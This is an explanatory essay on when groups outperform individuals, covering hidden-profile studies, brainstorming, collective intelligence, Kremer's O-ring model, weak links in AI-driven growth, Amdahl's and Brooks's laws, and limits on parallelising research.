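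These results make it risky to predict a group's performance from Steiner's task types alone. Typing a text looks additive, since each member could take a paragraph, but groups doing it beat only a randomly chosen member. However, Hu and colleagues did not test Steiner's main distinction. They treated the conjunctive, disjunctive and discretionary types as strategies for solving a problem and left them out of the 24 features. They did include his distinctions between divisible and unitary tasks and between maximising and optimising ones, which predicted less well alone than the full set did. The combination rule still sets a group's potential, but process losses also depend on features such as whether members can check an answer.

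### Assigning students to rooms

Harder problems give a group more work to share, but also more to coordinate. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues tested which effect is larger by asking people to assign students to rooms. Students valued the rooms differently, and the aim was to maximise total value while obeying rules about who could live near whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

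The experiment compared 196 groups of three with 234 individuals. Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. Everyone had already done similar problems alone, so Almaatouq and colleagues could identify the highest-scoring, fastest and most efficient member of each nominal group in advance. They defined efficiency as score divided by time taken.

On the hardest problems, groups were as fast as their fastest member and more efficient than their most efficient one, but on the easiest problems they were considerably less efficient than either of those members. The groups' solutions scored about an eighth of a standard deviation higher than a random member's and slightly lower than the highest-scoring member's.

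The time records help explain the pattern. Groups always found a first solution sooner than individuals did, and on hard problems they also reached their best solution sooner. But after finding their best solution, they spent longer exploring alternatives and agreeing to submit, and this delay was about the same for easy and hard problems. Suppose a group takes a fifth less time than an individual to find its solution but then loses one minute to this delay. On a two-minute problem it saves 24 seconds and ends up slower, while on a ten-minute problem it saves two minutes and finishes a minute sooner than the individual.

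Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that software could save the best solution so far, and that a leader could decide when to stop. But the groups' best solutions, submitted or not, were no better than those of the highest-scoring individuals.

The efficiency result is based on elapsed time. A group of three that works for six minutes uses 18 minutes of labour, so an employer who pays by the hour would usually get more from three people working on separate problems. A group makes more sense when one problem is urgent, such as allocating medical supplies after a disaster.

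Later work only partly supports the effect of complexity. Hu and colleagues studied 20 tasks, including room assignment, where they again found that small groups' advantage over a random member grew with complexity. In Whac-a-Mole, however, groups did worse relative to individuals as the game became more complex.

*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern on room assignment itself, with students who talked by video. On easy problems, groups scored 100% of the maximum and individuals 94%. On hard ones, groups scored 90% and individuals 94%, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment had only seven groups at each level of difficulty, and the analysis treated the three members of a group as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The hard problems involved assigning only eight students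 to six rooms. The study did not measure time, so its results are not evidence for or against the gains in speed.

### Facts that only one member knows

A group can in principle make a better decision than any of its members if each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, a problem in which the facts favour one option overall but each member's share of them favours another. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the most attributes that other students had rated as positive. In some groups every member read the full profiles, while in others each member read only part of them, though the four together had every fact.

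The table shows how Stasser and Titus split the facts in one version to make B look best. The numbers are counts of positive, neutral and negative facts, in that order.

| Candidate | Full profile | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 5, 1 |
| C | 4, 8, 4 | 1, 8, 1 |

Each member knew a different two of candidate A's eight strengths, while all four knew all of A's weaknesses. If they had shared everything they knew, they would have seen that A was the strongest candidate. In another version, Stasser and Titus gave half of each group facts that favoured B and the other half facts that favoured C, because they expected disagreement to make the discussion more thorough.

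| | Full profiles | Split facts favouring B | Split facts favouring B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

Discussion moved the fully informed students towards A but did not help the others. Only seven of the 38 groups with split facts chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred A from the start. The students knew that others might have different information, but they had to hand in the descriptions before the discussion, so they may have forgotten some of the missing facts.

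Stasser and Titus explain the failure partly by the fact that information is more likely to come up in conversation when more people know it. If each person independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. In the version that favours B, the group would hear on average 2.4 positive and 3.0 negative facts about A, and 3.0 positive and 1.2 negative facts about B. B would sound better even if nobody argued for a favourite. Stasser and Titus also expected people to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer, which would make the imbalance worse.

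Under this model, adding people who know only the shared facts tilts the discussion further toward those facts. With eight members instead of four, a fact everyone knows would come up 94% of the time, while a fact only one person knows would still come up 30% of the time. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports a similar pattern in earlier research, where larger groups talked longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone knew.

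The same article cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all of them. If that figure refers to odds, as is common in such analyses, a success rate of 80% with full information would fall to about 33%.

Talking more does not help a group if its members keep returning to what they all know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching award. The groups mostly discussed facts that all three members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups search harder for unshared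 information when they believe the problem has a demonstrably correct answer.

*Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of AI language models make many of the same mistakes as groups of people, so embarrassment or fear of disapproval is unlikely to be the whole reason people make them.

### Waiting to speak

Members of a brainstorming group don't need to agree on anything, but they usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working apart. When four people talk for 20 minutes, they share 20 minutes of speaking time, whereas four people in separate rooms have 80 minutes in total. In what psychologists call production blocking, people waiting for a turn may forget an idea, decide it's no longer worth mentioning, or stop thinking of new ones because they are listening.

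Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, tried to separate blocking from two other explanations, that people try less hard in groups and that they fear criticism. Telling people whether their ideas would be assessed individually or as a group made relatively little difference. In the last of their four experiments, they put people in separate rooms with microphones and used lights to show when somebody else was speaking. Some participants had to wait until nobody else was speaking, while the rest could speak whenever they liked. Those who had to wait produced at most about half as many ideas, even when they could not hear each other. Since everyone sat alone, waiting must have caused most of the loss.

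Hu and colleagues found that groups do well on creative tasks, but they compared groups with a single person. Brainstorming researchers compare a group with the merged lists of a nominal group, so their less favorable results don't contradict that finding.

Blocking causes more loss as a group grows, because the members share one conversation. Sixty people in an hour-long meeting have a minute each to speak. Writing avoids this because any number of people can type at once, but somebody then has to read what they wrote.

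### Whether some groups are good at everything

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a general intelligence factor. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, reported a similar factor for groups. They gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five, and groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. This group factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of a group's members. It was more closely related to how evenly members took turns speaking, the proportion of women, and members' social sensitivity, or ability to read other people's mental states.

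In the first of their two studies, the factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. To see what such a figure means, suppose that the scores on k tasks all have the same correlation r with one another, where r is zero or more. The share of the variance that the first factor accounts for is then

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks, a single factor accounts for 20% of the variance if the scores are unrelated, and 44% if the correlation between tasks is 0.3. So a factor can account for over 40% of the variance even when a group's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another.

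Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed the published data and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. They argued that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks, and that low effort could have produced some of the correlations. If a few groups barely try, they will score badly on every task, and scores will correlate across tasks even if ability at one is unrelated to ability at another.

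Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, replied with *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, a much larger analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a robust factor that also predicted performance on tasks outside the test, and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. This answers the worry that the original result was a fluke of small samples. It answers the point about effort less well, because a group that doesn't care about one task may not care about the next either.

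How much skill matters also depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023) used the 196 groups from the room-assignment experiment and found that members' average skill predicted performance better than social perceptiveness, diversity of skill and diversity of problem-solving style combined. They had measured skill on the same kind of problem that the groups solved, which favored it as a predictor. A single task also cannot show whether a general factor exists.

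A group's collective intelligence may depend most on its least socially sensitive member. Meslec, Aggarwal and Curseu (2016), in *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, gave 30 student groups an hour-long set of tasks and tested how well each student could judge emotions from photographs of eyes. The groups' collective intelligence correlated at 0.52 with the lowest member's score on the eye test, 0.48 with the average and 0.41 with the highest. Meslec and colleagues conclude that sensitive members cannot compensate for an insensitive one, which would make social sensitivity partly conjunctive. With only 30 groups, the differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

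Even if the factor is real, it describes how well groups perform relative to other groups, not relative to their own members. One group could outperform another on every task and still do worse on each one than its own strongest member.

### From small groups of strangers to experts and crowds

The groups in these experiments mostly worked for minutes or an hour on self-contained problems that needed little training. Hu and colleagues caution that real teams do specialised work within long projects, in changing conditions. Specialists have more knowledge that their colleagues lack, so they can gain more by pooling information and lose more by failing to. Colleagues who have worked together for years also know better whom to ask, which strangers in a laboratory have little time to learn.

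Differences in ability can make working together harmful. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which pairs made judgements about what they had seen. Pairs of similar ability did better together than their better member did alone, while pairs of very different ability did worse. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) explain this with a model in which partners compare how confident they feel. If their sensitivities, or abilities to detect a difference, are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is

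(s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive partners are together about 41% more sensitive than either alone. If one partner is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than the better partner alone, because both partners' confidence counts equally even though one has much better evidence.

A team may not make good use of its expert even when it knows who the expert is. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports experiments in which teams of AI models did group decision tasks from human psychology. Some teams were told which member had the relevant expertise. Teams performed worse than their expert in every mix of members.

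The best of three or six random people is far weaker than the best of a million. A small group can therefore beat its best member and still be far weaker than an outstanding expert. These experiments provide no evidence that six strangers talking together could match such an expert.

Six people form 15 pairs, so they can all talk to each other, but a million people form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many for that. Small-group experiments are useful for studying the teams within such a large population, but much less useful for studying the journals, markets and other institutions that carry information between teams.

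## Tasks that fail if any part fails

On a strictly conjunctive task, such as climbing while roped together, a group does only as well as its weakest member, so adding people at random tends to make its result worse. If ability follows a bell curve, the weakest member of a random group is on average as far below the mean as the best is above it. That distance is about 1.2 standard deviations for five people and 3.2 for a thousand. As a random group grows, its result falls further behind what its best member could do alone.

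Yet some of the most demanding conjunctive jobs, such as building an airliner, require a large group. Whether a group succeeds depends on how the parts of the job combine and on who does each part.

### The O-ring model

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because it launched in cold weather that made its O-rings, ring-shaped rubber seals, malfunction. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one was enough to destroy it. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around failures like this. Leaving out machinery and other capital, his formula is

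Expected output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker for each, and B is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Each q is a worker's skill, the average share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. A worker with a q of 95% might ruin one product in twenty or reduce the value of every product by 5%. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently.

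If a mistake in any step ruins a product, the chance that the product works falls quickly as the number of steps grows.

| Steps | Each step 99% reliable | Each step 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

Multiplying workers' success rates gives a lower result than taking the minimum. If ten workers each do one step and each succeeds 95% of the time, the finished product works only about 60% of the time. But improving any worker raises the group's success rate, whereas under the minimum rule only improving the weakest one does.

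Each step in the table is something that can go wrong, not a worker. Kremer points out that a mistake is no more likely when one worker puts on the bolt and another the nut than when one worker does both. A car has more steps than a bicycle because more things can go wrong with it. A large workforce can therefore share a ten-step job without adding steps, as long as dividing the work doesn't create new ways to fail.

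In this model, extra workers can't make up for a lack of skill. A restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Opening a second restaurant would double the number of meals, but they would still be mediocre.

The model also explains why strong workers end up together. Suppose two workers are 90% reliable, two others are 50% reliable, and each product needs two people. Pairing strong with strong and weak with weak gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 good products on average, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A firm that already has one strong worker gains more from hiring another, so it can offer higher pay. Kremer notes that secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, as the model predicts, but accepts that such patterns can have other causes.

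### How far strength makes up for weakness

Most work falls between a rope team and a pile of photographs to label. Economists describe this range with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers change the ratio in which they use the two by roughly σ%. σ is zero for left and right shoes, which people need in equal numbers, and infinite for two identical brands of salt.

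For n equally important parts with outputs x₁ to xₙ, a standard formula for the combined result is

Y = ((x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ) / n)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is infinite, r is 1 and the formula gives the average, which is the additive case divided by the number of parts. As σ approaches 1, the result approaches the nth root of the product of the parts. As σ approaches 0, it approaches the smallest part. The table shows the result for two parts when one stays at 1.

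| σ | Other part is 1 | Other part is 10 | Other part is 100 | Other part is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (additive) | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| 1 (product-like) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0 (minimum) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kremer's formula multiplies the workers' reliabilities together. Strength in one part can't make up for every weakness in another, as it could in a product without limits, because nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time. If one of ten workers is 50% reliable, the team succeeds at most 50% of the time, even if the other nine are perfect.

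When σ is below 1, the other parts limit the total even if one part is unlimited. The economist Charles Jones calls these limiting parts weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a σ of 0.3 for tasks across the US economy. They base this on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Most of these estimates are between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the estimates are an upper limit for σ between tasks.

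Data on computers also suggest that σ is below 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. By the formula, a part that becomes more abundant takes a smaller share of income only if σ is below 1. But this evidence is about a whole economy, and σ could be very different for a particular team or product.

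Different rules can also apply at different stages of the same process. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an earlier paper by Jones, treats the inputs to production as weak links but the finished goods as easy to substitute. For example, a car needs all its components to work, but a buyer choosing among ten cars needs only one good one.

### Choosing people and giving them the right part

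The minimum rule gives such poor results partly because it assumes the group's members are chosen at random. The weakest of ten random people is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the group can choose the ten most able people out of a thousand, the weakest of them is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and out of a million, about 4.3 above. A larger population therefore makes a selected team stronger, even though a larger random team is weaker.

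To form strong teams, people have to find each other and know who is good. Kremer gives the example of two dancers who had to go to New York to meet, since Fred Astaire was born in Omaha and Ginger Rogers in Independence, Missouri. He also shows that when employers can judge skill only by imperfect tests, strong and weak workers end up on the same teams and everyone has less reason to train.

Organisations can also give each part to the person who does it best. Suppose a job has ten parts, and the best all-rounder is 90% reliable at each. Working alone, that person completes the job 35% of the time. Now suppose ten specialists are each 99% reliable at their own part but only 50% reliable at the other nine. Any of them working alone would succeed about 0.2% of the time, but together, each doing their own part, they would succeed 90% of the time.

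In general, the two success rates are

Best individual = the highest value of q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ that any one person has

Specialised group = (best q₁) × (best q₂) × … × (best qₙ)

The group's rate can never be lower than the best all-rounder's, because the group's best performer on each part is at least as good at that part as the all-rounder. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses the same rule for a worker and a machine, assigning each task to whichever does it better.

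The group's advantage can disappear if passing work between people causes mistakes. Ten specialists who work in turn need nine handovers. If each handover is 95% reliable, the group's success rate falls from 90% to 57%, which still beats the all-rounder. If handovers are less than about 90% reliable, the all-rounder does better.

### Backups and checks

Even a well-chosen specialist sometimes fails, but a second person can try the same step. If two people attempt it independently and each is 95% reliable, both fail only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, more often than with one person who is 99% reliable, so extra workers can replace skill. Kremer's main model rules this out by fixing the number of workers per task, though he mentions backup pilots as an exception. He notes that with backups, it is best to pair the strongest workers with the weakest.

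It matters where the extra people go. The table compares ways of staffing ten steps with people who are each 95% reliable.

| Arrangement | People | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One person per step | 10 | 60% |
| Two complete teams working separately | 20 | 84% |
| Two people per step | 20 | 97.5% |

Two teams working separately both fail if one makes a mistake at step 3 and the other at step 8. If one person instead backs up another at every step, the project fails only if both fail at the same step. Each step becomes a disjunctive task, which needs only one correct attempt, but somebody has to recognise which attempt is correct. The attempts also have to fail for different reasons. If the first person fails 5% of the time at each of ten steps, and the backup fails in half of those cases, each step is 97.5% reliable and the project succeeds 78% of the time.

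Checking can catch a mistake before it wastes more work. Suppose each of the ten steps takes an hour and checks are free and perfect. If nobody checks until the end, each good product takes 16.7 hours of work on average. Checking after every step and discarding failures reduces this to 13.4 hours. If workers can redo a failed step without starting again, the average falls to 10.5 hours, and they eventually finish every product.

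When a mistake ruins the whole item, it is best to put the most reliable people last, because a late mistake wastes everyone's earlier work. Kremer describes Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure. Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if their work was acceptable.

### Whether teams follow their worst, average or best member

If a task is truly conjunctive, the weakest member's ability should best predict the team's results. *The role of intelligences in teams* describes a study by Neuman and Wright in which the cognitive ability of the lowest-scoring member predicted performance on conjunctive tasks. It also describes meta-analyses by Devine and Philips across many kinds of team, in which the average, highest and lowest scores were all positively related to performance, while the spread of scores generally was not.

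These relationships are modest. *Composition considerations for fluid teams* reports four meta-analytic correlations between team ability and performance. Three are about 0.3, which means each accounts for only about 9% of the variation in performance, and the fourth is close to zero.

The effect of the weakest member is also hard to separate from that of the average, because a team with a high average usually has a high minimum too. In random teams of three whose abilities follow a bell curve, the lowest score correlates at 0.77 with the average, but only at 0.29 with the highest score. So the average would predict results fairly well even if they depended only on the weakest member. Some researchers also choose one measure in advance. *Let's Get Out of Here!*, a study of escape-room teams, used the average because one or a few members could hardly have solved the puzzles alone.

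The type of work still seems to matter. *Human Performance Analysis of Processes for Retrieving Beidou Satellite Navigation System* reports earlier findings that the average ability of operators in nuclear control rooms predicted team performance. It suggests that the most skilled member may matter more where a team divides its work clearly and relies on specialists. *Two sides of the same coin* found that having a star inventor on a team increased the technological impact of its inventions but made them less novel.

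A team's worst-behaved member may limit it more than its least able member does. A team can give a weak mathematician an easier part, but it can't as easily keep a hostile member from affecting everyone else. *The influence of personality and ability on undergraduate teamwork and team performance* cites research showing that one negative person can disrupt a whole team, however agreeable the others are. Similarly, Meslec and colleagues found that groups' collective intelligence was most closely related to the social sensitivity of their least sensitive member.

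At a much larger scale, *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) tests a model in which an industry needs many capabilities at once. The model predicts that simple industries grow fastest in economies with few capabilities and complex ones in economies with many. Data on international trade and on employment in US and Brazilian cities fit this prediction, although differences in wealth or governance might produce a similar pattern.

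### Automating some parts of a job

Economists now use the O-ring model to study what happens when AI takes over some of a person's tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

Suppose a lawyer has ten hours for reviewing documents and planning strategy, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and the overall result is the two qualities multiplied together. Five hours on each gives 5 × 5 = 25. If software reviews the documents with a quality of 3, the lawyer can spend all ten hours on strategy, and the result rises to 3 × 10 = 30. The software helps even though it reviews documents worse than the lawyer did, and a less able human assistant would help in the same way.

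Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, and that firms may need to adopt several tools at once because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next. Gans uses the same reasoning in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, but warns that higher productivity may still leave fewer lawyers employed if demand for their services doesn't grow.

A whole job is harder to automate than a typical task. In the simplest case in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job's core tasks are independent. In that case, machines that can do 90% of all tasks can do every task in only 35% of ten-task jobs. The tasks in a real job often resemble each other, so the true share is probably higher.

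*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why firms might give AI even a step that it does badly. In one example, AI is 95%, 30% and 90% reliable on three consecutive steps. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives only the last one to AI, and the job takes 35.4 units of human time. If AI attempts all three, it succeeds just 26% of the time, but a person checks only the final result. Each check takes 4 units, so the job takes 15.6 units on average.

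The saving depends on the final check catching every mistake and on repeated attempts failing independently. If AI makes the same mistake each time, trying again won't help. Demirer and colleagues found some support for their model in data on how people use AI. AI did consecutive steps more often than chance would predict, and it was more likely to do a given step where it also did the neighbouring ones. They had to use a language model to order the tasks in each occupation, but they found similar clustering in business processes that practitioners had documented.

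### When machines can do every part

Weak links slow the benefits of automation as long as people still do some of the essential work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of all inputs, and raises total output by only 19%. In the formula above, an unlimited supply of one of two equal parts raises output by 19% if σ is 0.2, by 35% if it is 0.3 and by 100% if it is 0.5. The predicted gain therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

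In a simulation by Jones and Tonetti, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if past trends continue. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

The same formula supports the main counterargument, that bottlenecks disappear once machines can do everything. Suppose a project has 100 equally important parts and σ is 0.3. People produce 1 unit of each part, and a machine that takes over a part produces 1,000 units of it. The table shows how total output depends on what happens to the people the machines replace.

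| Parts automated | Freed workers do nothing | Freed workers help with the remaining parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99 | 7.2 | About 610 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If workers freed by automation do nothing, automating the last part multiplies output by about 140. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) likewise argues that the last tasks are much more valuable to automate than earlier ones, and that it is hard to see how full automation would not lead to explosive growth. If freed workers can help with the remaining parts, most of the gain comes from automating earlier parts. This requires extra people to be useful on the remaining parts, and in Kremer's model they are not.

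Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), by contrast, the share of tasks that people do always shrinks slowly in the long run, even if it eventually reaches zero.

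Physical work could be the last bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which machines need ten million times as much computing power for physical work as for cognitive work. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines can take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The numbers are illustrative, and doubling the growth rate would halve both times.

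## Work that must be done in sequence

A car factory can make engines, seats and wheels at the same time and then assemble them. Someone proving a theorem often can't work that way, because nobody knows what the fourth step should be until the third has succeeded. The same is true of a series of experiments in which each result determines what to try next. Extra people can't shorten a sequence like this. They may even lengthen it if one person has to take over from another, since someone halfway through a hard problem knows a lot that isn't in their notes.

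### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Most jobs contain some steps that people can share and some that they can't. The standard formula for such a mixture comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, defended single fast processors at a time when other engineers wanted to link many together, and Amdahl's law grew out of his argument. Let p be the share of a job, measured by the time it takes one worker, that n workers can divide evenly among themselves. Together they finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of

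Speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a survey would take one person 100 days, with ten spent writing the questions and conclusions and 90 spent interviewing. If only the interviews can be split up, ten people need 10 + 9 = 19 days, and a hundred need 10.9. However many people join, the survey takes more than ten days, so a group can never finish it ten times as fast as one person.

| Share of the job that people can split | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | A million workers | Limit |
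|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

Even in the bottom row, a million workers are only about a thousand times as fast as one. Real teams gain less speed than the table shows, because the formula assumes that dividing the work takes no time or effort.

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people seldom buy a bigger machine to do the same calculation sooner. They use it for a bigger calculation. He reported speedups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors when the problems grew along with the machine. If s is the share of the large team's time that goes on sequential work, his formula is

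Scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)n

If a survey office always spends ten days on writing and 90 on interviews, a hundred people can do in 100 days what would take one person 9,010 days. That is a speedup of 90, whereas Amdahl's law gave only nine.

Shi (1996) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. In the larger survey, writing takes 10% of the team's time but only 0.11% of the time one person would need for the whole job. Putting a p of 99.89% into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 90 again. A crowd can therefore take on a far larger survey than one person can, but it can't finish the original one in under ten days.

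### Brooks's law

Adding people slows some jobs down. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, gave the best-known explanation in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Newcomers to a software project have to learn how it works, and the people who teach them get less done in the meantime. Each newcomer also creates more pairs of people who may need to talk to each other.

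The time spent training newcomers matters most near the end of a project. Suppose two newcomers join a team of five programmers, spend a month learning, and each take up half of a colleague's time during that month. If five person-months of work remain, the original team would finish in a month, and the enlarged team would take slightly longer. If 20 person-months remain, the newcomers cut the time from 4 months to 3.3. With these numbers, adding the newcomers saves time only if the original team would need more than a month and a half to finish.

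The time needed for communication grows with the size of the team. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. If each person had to spend 1% of their time keeping in touch with each colleague, ten people would do the work of about nine, and fifty would do the work of about 25. A hundred people would do the work of one, because each would spend 99% of their time communicating.

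Large organisations avoid this by restricting who talks to whom. One coordinator can reach 99 colleagues through 99 links, although everybody may then have to wait for the coordinator. Brooks recommended a "surgical team", in which a few specialists work through a central organiser. Wu, Liang and Hu gave AI programming agents this structure in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026). These agents produced work of competitive quality and processed a similar amount of text to agents in other arrangements, but took longer to finish.

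Brooks admitted that his law was an oversimplification. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* points out that it covers only projects that are already late, so a manager can still add people early on. How much extra people help also depends on how easily they can divide the work. More cleaners get a hotel ready sooner, until they get in each other's way, but nine women can't make a baby in one month. Twenty years after the book came out, Brooks still called the law "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth", according to *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999). Managers often ignore it. The same article describes a British study in which about half of the managers whose projects had overrun by more than 30% added staff to try to rescue them.

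Large teams seem to do better in practice than the law would suggest. Schweik, English and colleagues analysed a large set of open-source projects in *Brooks' versus Linus' Law* and found that those with more programmers were more likely to succeed. This may be partly because promising projects attract volunteers. QSM, a company that sells tools for planning software projects, found that large teams in its database did not take notably longer than average. Extra staff seemed to help small projects deliver on time, but this benefit disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. On large projects, the harm was mainly to quality and cost.

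None of this evidence tests Brooks's law directly. That would require adding staff to a random half of a group of late projects and comparing when the two halves finished. The evidence does suggest that large teams aren't necessarily slow, which fits the typhoon-mapping experiment, where the biggest teams got the most done.

### More researchers and faster progress

Research is also harder to scale up than manufacturing, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least produce twice as many of the same goods. But a research team that repeats another team's work produces a second copy of the same paper, which is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can find different useful things to do and then combine the results.

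Economists describe this with a research production function. Holding existing knowledge fixed, its simplest form is

Rate of progress = constant × L^λ

Here L is the number of researchers, and λ (lambda) measures how well their work adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. Economists call the shortfall the "stepping on toes" effect.

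To estimate λ, researchers compare countries, industries or years that put different amounts into research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) lists the usual measures. Some studies measure research effort in money and others in full-time researchers. For output, they may use the number of patents or the growth in what an economy produces from given inputs. If a country with twice as many researchers gets 15% more patents, λ is about 0.2.

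That is also the average, around 0.2, of the earlier estimates pooled in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), though there were some signs that journals had published a biased selection. Individual estimates vary widely, from 0.10 to 0.85 among those listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). The economists Porter and Stern alone got values from 0.20 to 0.85 for rich countries by changing the statistical model.

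| λ | Basis | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Highest estimate listed | 50 times the progress | 126,000 times |
| 0.5 | Round figure for illustration | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.2 | Average of published estimates | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 0.10 | Lowest estimate listed | 1.6 times | 4 times |

The average is probably too low a measure of how well people can work side by side. When a field expands quickly, salaries rise and employers hire less able people, so the extra money buys less research than it seems to. But governments and companies spend more on fields that are already doing well, which makes the spending look more productive than it was.

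It is also hard to separate λ from the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a λ of 0.4 for software research, but notes that the most reliable estimates give only the ratio of λ to a second parameter, which describes how much harder each gain makes the next one. It puts this ratio at 1.25. Steady past growth would fit a λ of 0.4 and a second parameter of 0.32 just as well as 0.8 and 0.64. But a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up progress about 6 times under the first pair and 40 times under the second.

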